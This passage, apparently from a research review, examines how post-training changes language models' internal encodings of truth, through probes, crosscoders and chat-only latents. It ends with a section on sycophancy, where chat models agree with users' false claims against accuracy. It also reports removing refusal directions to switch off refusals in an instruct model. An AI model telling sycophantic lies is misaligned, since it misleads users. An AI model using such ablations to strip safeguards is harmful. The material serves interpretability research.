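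The base model's probe classified 95.91% of the statements about cities correctly when applied to the instruct model's activations, but only 81.06% when applied to the base model's own. The probe direction and the statements were the same in both cases, so the activations must have changed relative to the boundary between true and false.

This could mean that many individual statements moved to the correct side of the probe's boundary. But Du and colleagues' probe applies a logistic function directly to the dot product of activation and direction, without first centring the activations, so the boundary is fixed at zero. If post-training shifted every activation by the same amount, more statements might have landed on the correct side without changing their positions relative to one another. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations. Accuracy on the other five Llama datasets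 changed by less than four percentage points, so whatever happened was much stronger for cities.

It may also seem strange that the base model's probe works on chat activations when the chat activations themselves often fail in the base model. The two results are compatible because a probe reads a single direction, while a patch transfers a vector of several thousand numbers. Write the chat model's activation as

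h_chat = h_base + d

where d is whatever post-training has added. If d is perpendicular to the truth direction θ, then θ · d = 0 and the probe gives the same score as before. The base model's later layers still receive all of d, and d may disrupt them. On this account, the new material that Du and colleagues infer need not have anything to do with truth. It could concern the format of a dialogue, for instance. Patching only the component along θ would show whether the truth-related part still works in the base model, but they do not report such a test.

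### Which token the direction comes from

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how Du and colleagues obtained the truth direction. According to the main text, they used the prompt with four labelled examples and took the activation at its last token, when the model was about to output TRUE or FALSE. According to the appendix, they took the activation at the last token of the bare statement and used the four examples only for steering.

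The appendix is probably right, since it is more specific and gives the layers. But if the main text is right, the transfer results might mean only that the base and chat models encode the upcoming word TRUE or FALSE in the same way. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the final token of a prompt like this one already decode into words such as "true". Both models answer correctly about Paris, so a probe for the upcoming answer and a probe for truth would score the same.

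Different wrappers could produce different probe scores on a common misconception, and the difference could be mistaken for a changed representation. The researchers read Llama's activations at layer 12 of 32, which offers some protection because the network may not have computed its answer by then. Prompt wording can also affect a probe's score in other ways, so anyone repeating the experiment on misconceptions would need to know the exact prompt.

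### The refusal direction as a contrast

A direction learned in a base model does not always carry over to the chat model. Du and colleagues showed this for refusal of harmful requests. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the mean activations as before. The resulting direction in the Llama base model had very low cosine similarity with the directions in the SFT and instruct models.

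They then tried to switch refusal off and on in the instruct model, which refused 98% of harmful requests without intervention. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, removing the SFT checkpoint's direction cut it to 36%, and removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. On harmless requests, adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse every time, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of the time.

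This makes the truth results more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect a change when there is one. However, the comparison was not made under quite the same conditions in both models. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, which left fewer refusals from which to learn a direction. The researchers also took each direction from the token position that worked best in that model, which was the fourth from the end in the base model and the last in the instruct model. The directions might differ for that reason alone.

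In two other model families, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, Du and colleagues used the same layer and position for the base and chat models. Adding the base direction still produced far fewer refusals than adding the chat model's own, so the position can't be the whole explanation. They say that neither base direction transferred successfully, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. In the small Qwen chat model, removing the base direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% achieved by removing the chat model's own direction.

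Refusal directions seem to transfer more easily from instruct models to base models than the other way. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and co-authors in which refusal directions from instruct models also worked in base models. In the knowledge experiments, however, activations from post-trained models often failed in base models. Whole activations and single directions can evidently behave differently, which is another reason not to treat a failed patch as proof that every encoding in it has changed.

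A corrected misconception could behave like either truth or refusal in these experiments. The knuckle claim is a factual statement, so its encoding might carry over with the rest of the truth direction. But post-training rewards correcting a user's mistaken belief, just as it rewards refusing. A chat model could therefore keep the old encoding of the claim and deny the claim because of a direction that the base model barely used.

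### What dataset accuracy hides

The base model could already label most of the statements in these experiments correctly, so there was little need for post-training to change how the network encodes them. A probe that transfers well between base and chat models on statements about cities can still fail on answers that a chat model changes to please the user.

The dataset of scientific facts comes closest to the knuckle claim. Its 561 statements include "The process of aging is influenced solely by environmental factors", a false statement that someone could conceivably believe. Others are absurd, such as the statement that cacti store water in their ears. The Llama probes did worst on this dataset, and it would be useful to know which statements they got wrong.

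The reported accuracies don't show how many statements the probe classified differently in the two models. The base model's probe classified 77.05% of the scientific facts correctly in the base model and 80.86% in the instruct model, which is about 129 and 107 errors over 561 statements. These accuracies are possible if post-training corrected some errors and introduced none, in which case the classification changed for about 21 statements. They are also possible if the two sets of errors had nothing in common, in which case it changed for about 236. Either way, a few myths could be among the statements whose classification changed.

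Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, similarly object to averaging a model's answers, because forgetting one fact does not "average out" when the model recalls another. They therefore separately count the questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly after, and those that went the other way. Their counts concern outputs, but the same method would work for a probe. It would replace the 21-to-236 range with an exact number and identify the statements that moved.

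### Attention heads that stay truthful

More recently, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied smaller components called attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *The Truth Stays in the Family* examines which heads help to distinguish correct answers from invented ones, and whether the same heads do so after further training. It also includes a test on misconceptions.

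Each of their examples consists of a passage or image, a question and an answer. According to the passage in one example, the actress Isla Fisher was born in Oman. The question is which star of a certain film was born there, and the answer is correct. In another example, the hill described in the passage is in the Lake District, but the answer wrongly places the mountain visible from it in the Yorkshire Dales. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits of the data.

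They compared these scores within two families of models. One was Vicuna-7B and two models that other developers had built from it to handle images as well as text. The other was Qwen2.5-7B and two such descendants. Within a family, the text model's scores correlated with those of its descendants at between about 0.77 and 0.98. When the researchers used different data for the two models being compared, the correlation for the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which are unrelated, it was only 0.04 to 0.08.

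That last comparison provides the baseline that the storage maps lacked, and it makes a fairly convincing case that these heads are inherited. This is probably because further training changes attention heads very little. Choi and colleagues measured an average difference in the heads' weights of about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found similarly small changes in four model families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Post-training modified every tensor (array of parameters), but the mean cosine similarity between corresponding blocks stayed above 0.99. Chopra's Gemma experiments suggest that particular features can still change considerably even when overall measures are nearly identical.

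The study has limits as evidence about misconceptions. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so, as with the counting networks, the scores would not show whether the direction had turned between models. Vicuna was already a chat model, made by fine-tuning Llama on conversations, so the correlations in that family don't measure the change from base model to chat model.

More importantly, the scores measure agreement with the supplied material, which may be wrong. For one dataset, the researchers used passages that contradict the accompanying image, and for the text models they counted the answer that matched the passage as truthful. By that standard, a model given an article claiming that cracking knuckles causes arthritis would count as truthful if it repeated the claim.

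Choi and colleagues did apply base-model scores to chat models in a further experiment. They amplified the output of high-scoring heads and reduced the output of low-scoring ones, then asked the model to judge whether answers were factual or hallucinated. Using scores from the Llama 2 base model raised Vicuna's accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5%. They present this as evidence that truthfulness is inherited, but roughly half of the test answers were hallucinated, so giving the same verdict every time would score about 50%. Recall rose from 9% to 69%, while precision reached only 49%. The change seems mostly to have made Vicuna give one of the two verdicts much more often, without helping it distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones.

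The test on misconceptions used TruthfulQA, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 56.4% for truthfulness on its own, 56.9% with head scores from its base model, and 55.4% with head scores from the chat model itself. The standard deviation over three runs was up to 0.7 points, so the first two scores do not clearly differ. The heads that distinguish faithful from invented answers when a passage is available did little for truthfulness on questions without a passage.

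## Searching for features that exist only in the chat model

Du and colleagues found that patching activations from a chat model into its base model often failed, but the failures did not show what post-training had changed. Their truth probes could check only one direction, chosen beforehand. Another approach is to split both models' activations into thousands of candidate concepts and look for any that only the chat model has. This search could find a new encoding of false claims, or a new reaction to them, without researchers having to guess its form in advance.

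### One dictionary for two models

The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, which Chopra used to break Gemma 3's activations down into features. These features, also called latents, are directions in a large dictionary, and the autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of these directions. A latent's weight is zero on most texts, so only a few latents contribute to any one activation. Ideally each latent matches one concept, which researchers identify by reading the texts where the latent's weight is highest.

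Two dictionaries that researchers train separately, one on each model, are awkward to compare because two training runs can divide up the same concepts differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models. Its encoder reads the activations of both models on a text x and computes one weight fⱼ(x) for each latent j. Separate decoders then rebuild the two activations:

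h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ^base + b^base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ^chat + b^chat

Here dⱼ^base and dⱼ^chat are the latent's directions in the two models, and the b terms are constants. A latent is always on or off for both models at once, but its direction and length can differ between them. If dⱼ^base has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's activations. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

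Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, 1 when the latent's length in the base model is zero, and 0 when its length in the chat model is zero. Latents are usually called chat-only if Δ is 0.9 or above, base-only if it is 0.1 or below, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model. Most of the model-specific ones had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, offer an explanation based on a toy model. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, training uses them for shared concepts first. A latent that helps only one model has to cover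 several unrelated concepts to reduce the error enough to be learned. In their own comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Both teams describe their notes as preliminary.

### How a shared concept gets the label "chat-only"

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a more serious problem, which is that most of the latents their crosscoder identified as chat-only reflected something the base model had too. They trained the crosscoder, which had 73,728 latents, on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, a base model with two billion parameters, and its chat version. The activations came from layer 13 of 26, on both web text and chat logs. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 53,569 shared ones.

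The cause is the penalty that keeps the weights sparse. For each latent, the original crosscoder adds a term proportional to

fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖)

to the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this version the L1 crosscoder, and they identify two ways in which the penalty produces false chat-only latents.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a weak base direction altogether. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Accurate decoders would give a Δ of 0.85, which is too low for the chat-only label. Now fix the latent's weight at 1 and let the loss be the squared error plus 0.8 times the decoder's length. For a concept of strength c, the best length b minimises

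(c − b)² + 0.8b

The solution is b = c − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The chat decoder therefore shrinks to 0.6 and the base decoder to zero. This makes Δ equal 1, so the concept looks as if post-training created it.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but gives each model its own latent. For example, both models might represent "this is a popular myth" along the same direction, with the same strength of 1, but not always on the same texts. The table gives three invented cases. The crosscoder could use three latents, one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. It could also use two, a "chat-only" latent that fires on the first two texts and a "base-only" latent that fires on the first and third.

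| Text | Which model activates the concept | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents | Latents active with three | Latents active with two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article debunking the knuckle claim | Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| User mentioning the claim in a chat | Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forum thread repeating the claim | Base only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-latent and three-latent versions have equally good reconstructions and equal penalties, so the loss doesn't favour the three-latent version. In the two-latent version, the latent with Δ = 1 seems to show that only the chat model has a concept of popular myths, even though the base model activates the same direction on the first text.

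Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in the crosscoder in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes encode a concept the same way but apply it to different texts. A change of this kind would occur if post-training moved a misconception from the true side to the false side of a fixed truth direction.

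### Which chat-only latents survive

To find the false ones, Minder and colleagues developed a check that they call latent scaling. It takes the latent's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ^chat − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the chat direction is absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and for the crosscoder's reconstruction, to detect decoupling.

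Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latents in both invented examples fail this test. In the shrinkage example, the unreconstructed concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. In the decoupling example, the "chat-only" latent fires on two texts and the base model has the concept on one of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.5.

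Of the 3,176 latents, 2,132 were false by a looser standard, a ratio above 0.6. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 latents and below 0.2 for only 13, so the number that meet the paper's own cut-offs must be between 13 and 982.

The remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity. It keeps only the strongest weights across a batch of text, so that about 100 latents are active per token on average. It doesn't penalise the length of the directions, so training no longer pushes weak base directions to zero. The limit also discourages using two latents where one would do, because both count towards it. With this crosscoder, only 134 latents on the Gemma models were labelled chat-only, and just one of them had a ratio above 0.6.

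The table gives the results for all the pairs that the team compared.

| Models compared | Latents only in the later model, L1 | Of these, false | Latents only in the later model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
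| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning makes more limited changes than supervised fine-tuning. But new features may have developed despite the zero, because BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget. The crosscoder then found more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones didn't increase.

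### How much of the chat model's behaviour they explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting its answers. To test whether these latents affect them, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones across 512 conversations, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

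The gap was more than three times larger over the first nine tokens they measured than over the whole response. They skipped the first token for technical reasons. A chat model often commits to agreeing or disagreeing with a misconception in its opening words, so those words are a useful place to look.

Replacing the contributions of all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the early tokens. To compare the BatchTopK crosscoder with the L1 crosscoder on equal terms, the team also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. The top half of these closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. Most of the 1,588 latents in the top half have a Δ below 0.9, so the 50% can't be attributed entirely to the 134 chat-only latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest, but ranking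 the latents by latent scaling instead gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK.

The crosscoder's dictionary misses a good deal of chat behaviour. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. Whatever makes the chat model deny the knuckle claim could be in the unreconstructed part, in which case no latent would show it.

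Much of the difference also occurs at the template tokens, which mark where each turn of a dialogue begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens. Using the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top 1,588 latents.

This complicates the comparison, because the markers mean little to a base model. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and co-authors trained an earlier crosscoder on the same two models and avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. A latent that fires on a marker might therefore be missing from the base model only because the base model never learned to use that marker.

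### The latents for false information

Two of the 134 chat-only latents, 14350 and 62019, fire when a user states something false. Latent 62019 fires more strongly on the template tokens, which account for 48% of its activations, compared with 16% for latent 14350.

Latent 62019 has the highest Δ of the chat-only latents, at 0.953, and latent 14350 has a Δ of 0.930. From the formula, their directions in the base model are about 9% and 14% as long as in the chat model. Their error ratios are close to zero, but their reconstruction ratios are 0.22 and 0.33. When the 134 latents are ranked by reconstruction ratio, from least to most overlap with the base model, latent 14350 is 115th. So the base model's activations contain something along these directions when the latents fire, although less than the chat model's do.

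The paper's abstract calls its chat-specific latents causally effective and lists false information among their concepts, but Minder and colleagues report steering results only for refusal latents. For example, they added the direction of a latent that fires on harmful requests while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?". The model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions, but then described the process. When they used a latent that fires on stereotypes, the model warned that stereotypes about this topic were harmful before it discussed cheese. If the false-information latents work the same way, steering with them should make the model correct users who have said nothing wrong, but Minder and colleagues don't report trying this.

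### A new sense of falsity or a signal to correct the user

A latent that fires on false statements and exists only in the chat model could mean that post-training changed how the network encodes truth. It could also indicate that the user has made a mistake the reply should address. The network could compute that signal from an encoding of truth it already had, in which case the change would be much closer to a wrapper, although it would sit in the middle of the network rather than near the output.

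The correction signal seems the more likely of the two. A base model already has a truth direction that works on chat activations, at least for undisputed facts, so there was little need for post-training to create another. Most of the other latents that Minder and colleagues describe also concern the kind of reply a message calls for. One fires on requests for a summary and another on jokes. A third fires when a user asks for the current price of gold, but not when they ask what determines it.

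The crosscoder's design also supports this interpretation. A latent is called "chat-only" because of its decoder, but its encoder reads the activations of both models. Latent 14350 could therefore fire on false statements because the base model's activations mark them as false, even though it writes to a direction only the chat model uses. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the base model's activations to predict when the latent fires. If the probe succeeded on new statements, the base model must already have encoded most of the information the latent responds to.

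Several other experiments could separate the two interpretations:

- Put the same falsehood in a user's message, a news article, a quotation and the model's own earlier reply. An encoding of falsity should respond to all of them, whereas a correction signal should respond mainly when a user asserts the falsehood. The published descriptions mention only what users say.
- Have the user ask the model to play along with a false premise in a story. The premise is still false, but there is no longer anything to correct.
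- Suppress the latent, then ask the model to label the claim TRUE or FALSE. If the label stays FALSE but the model stops correcting users, the latent carried the correction and not the encoding of falsity.

Steering alone would be less informative. If adding the latent's direction made the model dispute that Paris is in France, the model might now represent the statement as false, or the direction might only be a signal to object.

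Post-training could also do something between these two and place more claims on the false side of an existing direction. In the decoupling example, the ideal solution still included a chat-only latent for the text on which only the chat model activated the concept. That latent would pass latent scaling because the base model doesn't activate the concept there, even though the direction existed before post-training. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that now activates on different texts.

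One reported result counts against this possibility. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose Δ was below 0.6, so the false-information latents are not close copies of a single latent that the base model also uses. But the network could spread its truth direction over many latents, and then no single one would match. Comparing latent 14350's direction with a truth direction θ from the same layer would be a more direct test. If their cosine similarity was high and the latent also fired strongly on the knuckle claim in the chat model, that would be good evidence that the claim had moved.

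Minder and colleagues did not systematically test these latents on common misconceptions, so how they respond to popular myths is an open question. If latent 14350 activates on obvious errors but not on the knuckle claim, it can't explain why a chat model denies that claim.

### Setting latents aside for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary from the start into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A is not used to reconstruct B, so its length in B is exactly zero throughout training. This removes the competitive pressure to be useful to both models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues blamed for uninterpretable latents.

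Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new design recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. The trade-off is worse for determining whether post-training created a new encoding, because false positives of this kind misled researchers using the L1 crosscoder.

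On real models, the researchers compared chat models from different developers rather than a base model with its own chat model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen latent that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A base model and its chat model are far more alike than Llama and Qwen, so they might not have enough real differences to fill the same 5% of the dictionary if it were reserved for them.

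Their test for exclusivity could be more useful here than the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. If the effect carried over, the other model already had an equivalent. Latent scaling checks only for the chat model's own direction in the base model, so it could miss an equivalent in a different direction. Translating latent 14350 into the base model and steering with it would show whether the base model can already use such a signal.

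### Reusing a dictionary from the base model

Researchers can also train a dictionary on the base model alone and apply it to the chat model. If it reconstructs the chat model's activations well, most of what that model represents must lie along directions that the base model also used. Lindsey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and co-authors that such dictionaries largely transfer.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from the base versions remained usable after instruction tuning, and the features were stable.

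These results are compatible with Chopra's finding that latent weights can change considerably during fine-tuning. Reconstruction can stay accurate when different latents fire, as long as the dictionary contains the directions needed to reconstruct the chat model's activations. The dictionary can therefore transfer well even if a misconception moves from the true side to the false side.

The same kind of dictionary could help detect such a move. Lindsey and colleagues point out that researchers can run one prompt through both models and see which of the base dictionary's latents fire in only one of them. If a latent fires on false statements in general, researchers could check whether it fires on the knuckle claim in the chat model but not in the base model. They can't check this directly with a crosscoder, because each latent has a single weight for both models.

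In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a dictionary trained on the original model and continue training it after the model is fine-tuned, to see how its latents change. They can match each latent to its earlier version, so they can follow concepts that fine-tuning has altered as well as look for new ones.

### Shared latents can change too

The search for chat-only latents would also miss a truth direction that post-training had rotated. A shared latent has similar lengths in the two models, but its directions can differ. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% did, leaving about 24,000 that did not. If post-training had rotated the encoding of truth without changing its strength, the change would be among these latents.

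Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand such cases in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some where the two directions were negatively correlated. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the same concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that shared latents with low similarity often fire on a single token in a specific context, so these latents are unlikely to represent something as general as truth. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and left the shared ones largely unexplored.

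Their description of the false-information latents is also based on one layer of a small model. The Llama comparisons confirm that the L1 penalty produces latents that falsely appear to be chat-only in two other models, one larger and one smaller, but they don't show that those models have latents for false information. A crosscoder trained at layer 13 also can't reveal a change that begins after that layer, and Jain and colleagues could often trace the wrappers in their counting networks to the later half of the network.

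## Answers changed to please the user

Minder and colleagues found latents that fire when a user states something false, so a chat model probably registers many such errors, but it does not always correct them. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A chat model that denies the knuckle claim when asked a neutral question may still accept it from a user who says they believe it.

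Post-training seems to change which speaker a model defers to most. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, including some from TruthfulQA. They added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. All four base models switched most often when the paragraph appeared as the assistant's own earlier turn. Three of the four instruct models switched most often when it came from the user, and Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. These results compare speakers within each model, so they don't show that instruct models are more easily misled overall.

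### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for an internal difference between base and chat models that might explain sycophancy. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils at sea level
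- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as having told a jury the correct information

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each type except the ethical one, for which the researchers used 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset. For the empirical statements, they asked Gemini for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts, so the false ones are mostly altered facts rather than popular myths.

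The sycophancy dataset uses science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Ying and colleagues first asked the model each question on its own and recorded its answer. They then asked again, this time adding an invented biography that presents the user as an expert, along with the answer the user believes is right. Suppose the model first chose A. If the user favours D and the model switches to D, that is a sycophantic lie. In the honest counterpart, the biography and question are the same, but the user favours A and the model says A.

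The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the cases apart by detecting agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution by including cases where the assistant agrees with a user who is right, which make up 29% of its non-sycophantic examples.

### Probes that miss sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers.

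A probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves scored above 0.95, so the information was present. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports scores above 0.90 for probes trained on sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

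They conclude that a network has truth directions of varying generality. To find the domain-general ones, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the domain-general directions, they trained a separate probe on each dataset. These domain-specific probes still worked on their own datasets but were close to chance on most others.

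A probe could work on every dataset even if the network has no single, general notion of truth. The activations of Llama 70B have 8,192 dimensions, enough for a probe to add together one direction for facts and another for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The joint probe was also trained on sycophantic answers, so its success doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie.

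### The base and chat models compared

To compare the chat models with their base models, Ying and colleagues left out the ethical statements and trained new probes in each model on the other four types. On sycophantic answers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The 3B Llama pair showed the same pattern. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so a constant shift in all the activations can't explain the drop.

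The result replicated less robustly in the 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 pairs, where the drop appeared only when the researchers raised the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 1. A stronger penalty favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Whether post-training separated sycophancy from factual truth in Qwen therefore depends on which of many possible probe directions one compares.

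Ying and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. They used a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations, Σ:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of two probes. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension equally, although the activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of them. In an invented case with two uncorrelated dimensions, the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes appear nearly opposed. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the activations hardly vary along the dimension on which the probes disagree.

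Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation, on the test data, between the transferred probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the test dataset itself. The latter probe separates the examples almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually do well too.

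The weighted cosine between facts and sycophancy was lower in the chat models, but for the same reason this adds little independent evidence beyond the drop in AUROC. The cosine can also fall while both probe vectors stay the same. In the example, raising the variance of the second dimension from 1 to 5 lowers the cosine from 0.83 to 0.38.

### Whether post-training reorganised the representation

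Ying and colleagues infer that post-training pushes sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The base-model results weaken this inference, because even the base models did not encode sycophantic answers as ordinary falsehoods in a way these probes could read reliably. With a score of 0.74, the probe misranks about 26 of every 100 pairs in the base models, compared with 38 and 41 in the two chat models.

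The base and chat models may also have been tested on different answers. Ying and colleagues built the dataset from a model's own replies, but they don't say whether they did this separately for each base model or reused the chat model's replies. If they did it separately, the two models probably changed their answers on different questions, and 0.74 and 0.62 come from different tests. If they reused the replies, the base model was tested on answers it had not given, and a "lie" was an answer that contradicted the chat model's view. The base model's probe would then have a task closer to ordinary fact-checking, which might be easier.

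Even if both models read identical text, post-training could have lowered the fact probe's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.62 without changing how the model represents factual statements, including those about triangles and Frodo. Suppose the probe's scores for honest and sycophantic answers are normally distributed with equal spread. The averages are then 0.91 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.74 and 0.43 apart at 0.62. A new signal that accompanied sycophantic answers and slightly overlapped the probe's direction could bring the averages that much closer. A signal that doubled the spread of scores in both groups would lower the AUROC by about as much.

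A new signal perpendicular to the fact probe, and so not overlapping with it, could weaken transfer only from sycophancy to facts, because a probe trained on sycophantic answers would learn that signal. Ying and colleagues found weaker transfer in both directions, so a perpendicular signal cannot be the whole explanation.

Running the base model's fact probe on the chat model's sycophantic answers would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers trained a new probe for each model. They also didn't test the fact probes on MMLU answers with no user opinion in the prompt. If transfer had fallen there too, the cause might be how chat models process multiple-choice answers rather than sycophancy.

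*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a below-chance probe score does not by itself show that a network no longer represents the truth. In one such case, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, ranking most pairs backwards. The probe had presumably learned to detect whether a statement followed the instruction, and true and false statements were still separable.

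### Registering the error and agreeing anyway

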